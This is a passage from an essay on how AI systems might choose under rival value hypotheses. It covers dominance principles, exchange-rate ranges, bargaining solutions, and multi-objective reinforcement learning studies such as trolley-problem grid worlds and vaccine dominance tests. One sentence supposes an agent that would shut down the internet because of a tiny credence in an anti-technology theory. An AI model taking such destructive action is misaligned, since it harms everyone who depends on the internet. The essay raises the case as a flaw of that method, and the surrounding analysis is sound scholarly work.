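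Lederman points out that "better for each person" has an appeal that "better in each dimension" lacks, because marbles and matchsticks have no interests. Value hypotheses have no interests either, but they are rivals, which marbles and matchsticks are not. The AI should play if it learns that A is correct, and also if it learns that B is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the sure thing principle among the standard axioms of expected utility theory. It says that if an agent ought to choose something whether or not a certain fact holds, the agent ought to choose it. To refuse the game, the AI would have to reject that principle for the question of which hypothesis is correct.

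Anyone who thinks the hypotheses are incommensurable should therefore reject Negative Dominance, at least for outcomes described without saying which hypothesis is correct. Anyone who keeps it for those outcomes has to give up within-hypothesis dominance, and with it the only part of Tarsney's result that holds without comparisons between hypotheses.

Rejecting it has less serious drawbacks here than in Mira's case. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* suggests a weaker replacement, on which a lottery is better only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one outcome of the alternative. These outcomes can differ from one completion to another. The Hard Game meets this condition because one of its results is better on A and the other is better on B. Tarsney and colleagues say this replacement will appeal most to people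 who think that incomparability is really indeterminacy between complete rankings. An AI with two rival hypotheses is in a similar position.

Background uncertainty also makes Negative Dominance much weaker. Suppose the rest of the world might be very good on both hypotheses or very bad on both. Then at least one possible overall result of playing is better on both hypotheses than at least one possible overall result of refusing, so Negative Dominance no longer forbids a preference for playing. A defender of Negative Dominance could apply it separately to each possible state of the rest of the world, and argue that if refusing is permissible in every state, it is also permissible when the AI doesn't know which state is actual. But Methuselah's closed box gave some reason to doubt that kind of argument.

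Tarsney and colleagues prove that if all outcomes are comparable, a few further principles about people's prospects make nearly all finite lotteries comparable too. The proof first replaces the people in each possible outcome with different people, so that nobody could exist in more than one. It then moves everybody into a single state without changing anybody's chances, which turns a comparison of lotteries into a comparison of two huge populations. Anyone who accepts those principles can't hold that two lotteries lack a ranking just because neither dominates the other. They could still accept Tarsney's rule as an account of what is permissible, but they would have to explain why choosing the worse lottery is permissible.

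### A range of exchange rates

Complete incomparability is an extreme view. Developers who cannot name an exchange rate may still be sure that a unit on B is worth between half a unit and two units on A. A natural policy is to require an option only if it dominates at every rate in that range. With the Laplace backgrounds of the running example, both centred on zero, the earlier calculation for a single rate gives these results.

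| Admissible values of *k* | Dominates at every rate | Higher expected value at every rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | Act | Act |
| 0.5 to 2 | neither option | Act |
| 0.5 to 5 | neither option | neither option |

The middle row is disappointing, since everybody who accepts the range agrees that Act has the higher expected value.

The levels need limits too. If the developers cannot bound the distance between the centres of the two backgrounds, dominance never requires Act, however precisely they know *k*.

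Another policy is to build a single partial ordering from the comparisons that hold at every admissible rate, and apply Russell's test to it. This policy is never more lenient, because the partial ordering contains fewer comparisons than the ordering at any single rate, and so has more closed sets to test. It can be stricter if there are gaps between the admissible rates. Suppose one developer is sure that *k* is ½, another is sure that it is 2, and three cases are equally likely.

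| Payoff in the hypothesis's own units | A correct, first case | A correct, second case | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Act | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Act dominates at both rates. When *k* is ½, for example, Wait's payoffs in order are 2, 2.5 and 8, and Act's are 2, 3 and 10. But Act doesn't dominate on the stricter test. The set of payoffs that are at least 8 on A or at least 5 on B is closed under every improvement on which the developers agree, and Wait's payoff is in that set two times out of three, while Act's is in it only once.

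If one of the developers must be right, Act dominates at the correct rate, and the stricter test discards useful information. If their numbers only mark the ends of a vague range, a rate of 1 is also admissible, and Act doesn't dominate at that rate. The two tests always agree when there are two hypotheses, fixed zero points and no gaps in the range, because every closed set then corresponds to some admissible rate. With three or more hypotheses, they can disagree even without gaps.

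### Partly ordinal, partly cardinal

The statisticians Christoph Jansen, Georg Schollmeyer and Thomas Augustin have developed a version of dominance for mixed information of this kind. They start with an ordering of results, which can be partial, and an ordering of some of the *gaps* between results. One option has generalised stochastic dominance over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects both orderings.

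If nothing is known about the gaps, this is ordinary dominance for a partial ordering. If each hypothesis determines the proportions of all its own gaps, and nothing connects the hypotheses, it amounts to requiring an expected value at least as high on every hypothesis. Between these extremes, even limited information about the gaps can rule out bad options. In Carr's example of the charity and the school, ordinal dominance permitted a coin flip that risked a bombing for one extra dollar. To rule this out, we need to know only that the gap between the smaller donation and the bombing is larger than the gap between the two donations, not how many times larger.

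Gaps can be compared across hypotheses too. If the AI's developers agree only that Act's gain on A is at least as large as its loss on B, then Act is at least as good as Wait whenever the credence in A is one half or more. They don't need a rate or a comparison of levels. If they accept the range from 0.5 to 2, generalised dominance ranks Act above Wait, whereas dominance at every rate did not rank them.

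This extra power comes from building in expected value from the start, because detailed information about gaps leaves the admissible utility functions almost no room for caution about value within a hypothesis. With full information about gaps, generalised dominance also requires taking every extreme long shot whose expected value is higher on all the hypotheses.

### When nothing dominates

Rival hypotheses often disagree, so an AI that relies on dominance will often find that neither of two options dominates the other. The simplest policy is to treat both as permitted. This fits Tarsney's rule, but it allows the AI to make a poor sequence of choices when it receives two offers, one after the other.

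| | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | +3 | −1 |
| Second offer | −4 | +½ |
| Both | −1 | −½ |

The AI may accept each offer, and if it accepts both, it ends up worse off on both hypotheses. If the second offer is instead −1 on A and +3 on B, the AI may refuse each offer, and if it refuses both, it misses a certain gain of 2 on each hypothesis.

Francis and Gustafsson note that arguments of this kind against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best arguments against circular preferences. The AI can avoid the loss by assessing whole plans. But it then has to foresee later offers or remember earlier ones, and whether it may accept an offer depends on its history. Tarsney's Minimalism rules out this remedy because it assesses each choice separately.

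Permissions also change oddly when options are added. Act and Wait are both permitted when they are the only options, but adding a slightly better version of Act rules out Act and leaves Wait permitted. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that theories with incommensurable values typically violate the axiom that forbids this pattern. A stricter rule, adapted from Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it is best on at least one admissible weighting of the hypotheses. But Lederman observes that Mira could then keep what she has if offered either trade alone, and would have to give it up if offered both, because on every weighting at least one of the trades is better than keeping it.

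An AI could instead keep to a default and leave it only for an option that dominates. Lederman mentions that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo. A default protects the AI from the loss in the table, because the AI refuses the first offer. But the AI also misses the certain gain of 2 on both hypotheses, unless the two offers arrive as a package. The AI's choice also depends on which option is the default, since it will keep to Wait even if it is 99.9999% sure of A, or to Act even if it is equally sure of B.

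Deferring to people avoids building an answer into the AI. It works best if the people know something the AI doesn't, such as how they would trade off the two kinds of value. If they also find the options incomparable, they may answer differently at different times, and the AI can end up accepting both offers in the table by following their instructions. Conflicts between hypotheses are also likely to be common, so people would have to answer many questions, and the AI would still need a default for when nobody replies.

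The last possibility is to settle conflicts as if a delegate for each hypothesis were bargaining with the others. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have developed this approach using John Nash's bargaining solution. For each option, you take its gain on each hypothesis over the disagreement point (what happens if the delegates fail to agree), raise each gain to the power of the credence in that hypothesis, and multiply the results. The option with the highest product wins. Rescaling a hypothesis multiplies all the products by the same factor, so bargaining requires no exchange rate between hypotheses. Like Borda scoring but unlike within-hypothesis dominance, it takes account of credences.

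Bargaining handles packages well, since the delegates would accept the two offers that together bring 2 on both hypotheses. But if only Act and Wait are available and Wait is the disagreement point, B's delegate would never agree to Act, so the AI waits whatever its credences. The disagreement point matters even when every option improves on it. Suppose the credences are equal, one option brings 4 on A and 1 on B, and another brings 2 on A and 3 on B. If disagreement brings 0 on both, the second option has the larger product of gains (2 · 3 rather than 4 · 1) and is chosen. If disagreement instead brings −9 on B, the first does (4 · 10 rather than 2 · 12). B loses influence because failing to agree would be worse on B. When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if they walked away. There is no such fact for value hypotheses, so a developer has to choose the disagreement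 point, and that choice can decide the outcome just as an exchange rate would.

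## Learning agents with several reward functions

Developers have built agents that act on several value functions at once. Most of these agents settle conflicts between the functions with an exchange rate or a vote. A few compare whole probability distributions and discard dominated options. No published system appears to implement Tarsney's background argument, because none accounts for the value that exists regardless of what the agent does.

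### Trolley problems on a grid

An early example is *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward function with one for each ethical theory and gave the agent a credence in each theory.

Their agents acted in a small grid world where a runaway trolley heads for *X* people, with *X* between 1 and 10. An agent that reaches a switch in time can divert the trolley towards a single bystander. The utilitarian function counts everyone harmed, while the deontological function counts only harm that the agent causes.

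| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −*X* |
| Deontological value | −1 | 0 |

An agent with equal credences that maximises expected choiceworthiness should divert the trolley when *X* exceeds 2. Multiplying the deontological row by 10 only changes its unit, but the agent should then divert the trolley only when *X* exceeds 11, which never happens in this environment. The same rescaling strongly affected what the trained agents did.

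Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its scale. In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory and has a fixed voting budget for each episode. At each step, the networks vote for or against every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Because the agent adds up votes, it doesn't need to convert the theories' values to a common scale.

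Nash voting produced mixed results. In the basic trolley problem, both networks spent their whole voting budget on their preferred action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, the networks learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first. Another version added the option of pushing a large man onto the track and put two people on the side track. Diverting the trolley was then second best on both theories, which made it a natural compromise, but the Nash voting agent almost never chose it.

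Variance voting applies the variance rule to the expected future value of each action. To get one exchange rate for a whole series of decisions, Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the states the agent encounters, which resembles the broad version of the rule. The agent diverted the trolley more readily as *X* increased, and it chose the compromise when the credences were similar. However, the states an agent encounters depend on its policy, which depends on the exchange rate. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which the calculation never converges.

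Variance voting also remained sensitive to useless options. Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday button worth −300 to the utilitarian and −10 to the deontologist. The agent never pressed it, but in many cases adding the button made the agent leave the trolley alone instead of diverting it. A simplified calculation for *X* = 5, which treats the possible results as the only options, shows why. The button raises the value of one deontological unit from 4 utilitarian units to about 31. The button made no difference to the Nash voting agent.

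They also considered choosing a theory at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the credences. But an agent with 0.1% credence in a theory opposed to all technology would then eventually shut down the internet if it could.

Variance voting respects one kind of dominance, because it never picks an action with a lower expected value than another available action on every theory. But it compares only expected values, and it subtracts the average over the available actions from each one, so any value the agent can't influence cancels out before the vote. The agent would act the same way whether the rest of the universe was empty or full of beings whose welfare it knew nothing about.

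### Recent work on moral credences and multiple rewards

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Simon Kolker and colleagues let each theory use its own kind of value, such as a number for one and a yes or no for another. When priorities between theories don't settle a choice, their planner first removes any policy that is worse in expectation than another on some theory and no better on any. For each possible result of the remaining policies, it records an objection under a theory if, by that theory, another policy could have turned out better and was also better in expectation. The planner adds up the objections, weighted by the probability of each result, and picks the policy with the lowest total.

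Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla. The planner takes the insulin when a theory concerned with Hal and one concerned with Carla have equal priority. It still does so when they add an absolute ban on stealing with the same priority, although total objections rise from 0.109 to 0.237. The planner counts an objection from any theory equally, which sets a rate of exchange between theories even though it never converts deaths into an equivalent number of thefts.

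Szabo and Modgil do use a single scale, maximising expected choiceworthiness on the theories' unnormalised scores. Unusually, they let the credence in a theory differ between actions. For example, a robot with little computing power should put less trust in a utilitarian forecast than in a simple rule.

| | Score for left room | Score for right room | Credence for left room | Credence for right room |
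|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 | | |

The robot goes right, although both theories favour the left room. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall. They don't regard the result as a flaw.

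The comparison works only if the theories' levels are comparable. An admission counts the same in every department, but it isn't clear that a score of 3 on one theory is better than a score of 1 on another. If we subtract 3 from both scores in the second row, which preserves everything that theory implies about the rooms, the totals become 1 and 0 and the robot goes left. With ordinary credences, this shift wouldn't change the robot's choice. So these context-dependent credences need the same level comparisons as dominance across hypotheses, and using the numbers as given assumes those comparisons without justifying them.

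In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) questions whether scores are the right starting point. He describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that scores every action from five moral perspectives and combines the scores. He objects that this oversimplifies moral conflict, and that further thought about a situation can change what the scores should have measured. He proposes a system that weighs reasons in natural language instead. This system would learn how much weight to give competing considerations in context, so it would still need some way to compare them.

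Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that developers can give moral goals a separate reward function or combine them with the user's other goals in a single function, which puts all the goals on one scale. They also point out that "good" comes in degrees while "right" does not. The category "right" therefore doesn't determine how large the reward for right action should be, and ordinal hypotheses raise the same problem.

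Some developers of language models put rewards on one scale by normalising them, as Liu and colleagues do. *Decomposer* (2026) uses their method to train a model that turns written music into programs. Normalising gives the rewards equal variances, but not necessarily equal influence on the total. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards increase each other's covariance with the total. Suppose three rewards have equal weights and variances, and the first two are identical while the third is independent of them. Each of the first two then has twice the third's covariance with the total.

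Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar problem with one way of setting voting budgets. Suppose each theory's budget equals its credence, and casting *n* votes uses *n*² of that budget. Utilitarianism with 60% credence then beats deontology with 40%, by 0.77 votes to 0.63. But if we split deontology into two variants that have 20% each and agree about the case, they cast 0.89 votes in total and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving the theories equal budgets and multiplying their votes by credence. Developers who add up correlated rewards need a similar safeguard, or a hypothesis could gain influence merely because they trained two reward models for it.

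### Dominance between distributions of returns

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is closer to the methods in earlier sections. The agent receives a list of rewards, one for each objective, and a utility function combines the totals into a single number. If nobody knows that function, the agent can look for a set of policies that are best under different versions of it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends this approach for serving people with different values. A person then chooses from the set, so the agent never needs an exchange rate between objectives.

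A policy can have a lower average on every objective than another and still suit a particular user better. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, give the example of a patient who wants to balance effective treatment and comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two. One plan has an even chance of full effectiveness with no comfort or full comfort with no effectiveness. The other always gives 0.45 of each. The first plan has a higher average on both objectives (0.5), but its expected utility is 0, while the second plan's is about 0.20.

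*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposes a form of stochastic dominance for people who will carry out a policy only once. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a policy's return is at most *v* on every objective. One policy dominates another if its *F* is at least as low at every *v* and lower at some *v*. The paper's algorithm tries each option repeatedly, counts how often each combination of rewards occurs, and keeps the options that no other option dominates.

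In a test on five imaginary vaccines, rated from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness, the algorithm had correctly identified the two undominated ones after about 120,000 trials.

| | Safety rating | Effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 2 (10%), 3 (10%), 4 (80%) | 0 (5%), 1 (5%), 2 (90%) |
| Vaccine 3 | 1 (20%), 3 (20%), 5 (60%) | 0 (10%), 3 (10%), 4 (80%) |

Vaccine 3 has the higher average on both ratings, but it doesn't dominate, because only Vaccine 3 can have a safety rating as low as 1, which a very cautious patient might prefer to avoid.

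Röpke and colleagues extend the approach to sequences of decisions. Their version of dominance also requires the better policy to strictly dominate on at least one objective taken separately. Their algorithm stores a set of possible return distributions for every action in every state. It works backwards from later states to earlier ones, removing dominated distributions along the way. They tested it on randomly generated problems with two objectives.

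| States | Actions | Steps | Undominated policies, on average | Share also undominated in expected value | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 40% | 81 seconds |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 372 | 6% | 1.8 hours |
| 15 | 4 | 7 | 639 | 3% | 17 hours |

Even a problem with 15 states leaves hundreds of policies for a person to choose from. Röpke and colleagues can reduce the set further by removing policies that a mixture of others dominates, but about half remain in the largest problems.

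### Which utility functions does the guarantee cover?

Both papers assume that utility increases with each objective. Their main guarantee, that a dominant policy has at least as high an expected utility, also requires that a gain on one objective never makes a gain on the other more valuable. For a smooth utility function *u*, this means

∂²*u*/∂*x*₁∂*x*₂ ≤ 0.

The patient who wants a balance violates this condition, because comfort is worth more to that patient when the treatment works. Suppose a third plan has a 40% chance of full effectiveness and full comfort, and otherwise gives neither. The first plan dominates it by both definitions, so the algorithms would discard the third plan. But the third plan's expected utility for this patient is 0.4, and the first plan's is 0. Russell's repaired test would keep the third plan because it is more likely to deliver both goods at once.

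The condition is harmless when the components are rival value hypotheses rather than objectives that matter together. Only one hypothesis is correct, so a gain on A can't make a gain on B more or less valuable. Expected utility is a credence-weighted sum with one term per hypothesis, so the derivative above is zero. A policy that dominates in the sense of Röpke and colleagues also satisfies within-hypothesis dominance.

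The reverse doesn't hold, because the algorithms' test also depends on how the rewards are correlated. The correlation matters to a patient who will experience both safety and effectiveness, but not to an AI that is unsure which of two hypotheses is correct. For such an AI, the algorithms would keep some policies that within-hypothesis dominance rules out.

### Adding a background

These algorithms already store distributions, so adding an independent background to each one would be a small change, but it could have a large effect on the vaccine example. Vaccine 3 dominates on safety if the safety background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of at least 11.2 rating points. On effectiveness, a scale of about 0.65 is enough. A safety background of that size is more than twice as wide as the rating range, but a patient's uncertainty about the rest of their lifetime health might well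 be that large.

The same change would shorten the long lists of policies, because with enough background uncertainty, a policy dominates any other that has a lower expected value on every hypothesis. In the largest problems of Röpke and colleagues, the list could shrink from 639 policies towards the roughly 20 (3%) that are undominated in expected value. The hypotheses would still conflict over the remaining policies.

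Finding the background distribution is harder. A reward model is trained to score an answer or a completed task, not the rest of the world. Developers would need each value hypothesis to cover whole outcomes, including the parts the AI can't affect, and a defensible estimate of how uncertain the AI should be about those parts.

They would also have to apply dominance to the right total. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes utility functions that apply to average outcomes, to whole trajectories or to individual rewards. Unless utility is linear, the best policy can depend on which of these is used. Even a whole trajectory is not enough for Tarsney's argument, because it leaves out the background.

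Dominance within each hypothesis needs nothing further, but dominance across hypotheses also requires comparing levels of value between them. Current training methods tend to remove the information needed for those comparisons. When Liu and colleagues normalise the scores for a group of answers, the average score on each reward becomes 0, whether the answers were all excellent or all terrible. These zeros are convenient for training, but they don't show that an average answer is equally good on every hypothesis.

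Another difficulty arises if the background has a worst possible value. Vaccine 3 can then never dominate Vaccine 1 on safety, for the same reason that the Basic Gamble fails with such a background. The task rewards are also bounded, since the algorithm of Hayes and colleagues needs a minimum and maximum return in advance, and the trolley agents could harm only a limited number of people. These bounds are not a problem in themselves, because Tarsney's simple payoffs are bounded too.

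Thin tails also prevent strict dominance, though the failure may be too small to matter. With a normal background whose standard deviation is 20 points, Vaccine 3 falls behind on safety in roughly the lowest 3.5% of the distribution. With a standard deviation of 100, it falls behind only at levels about nine standard deviations below the centre. A developer could reasonably ignore the second failure, but an algorithm that requires strict dominance would keep both vaccines in either case. Storing a heavy-tailed background in a finite table would also prevent strict dominance, because the table has a lowest entry even if the true distribution has none.
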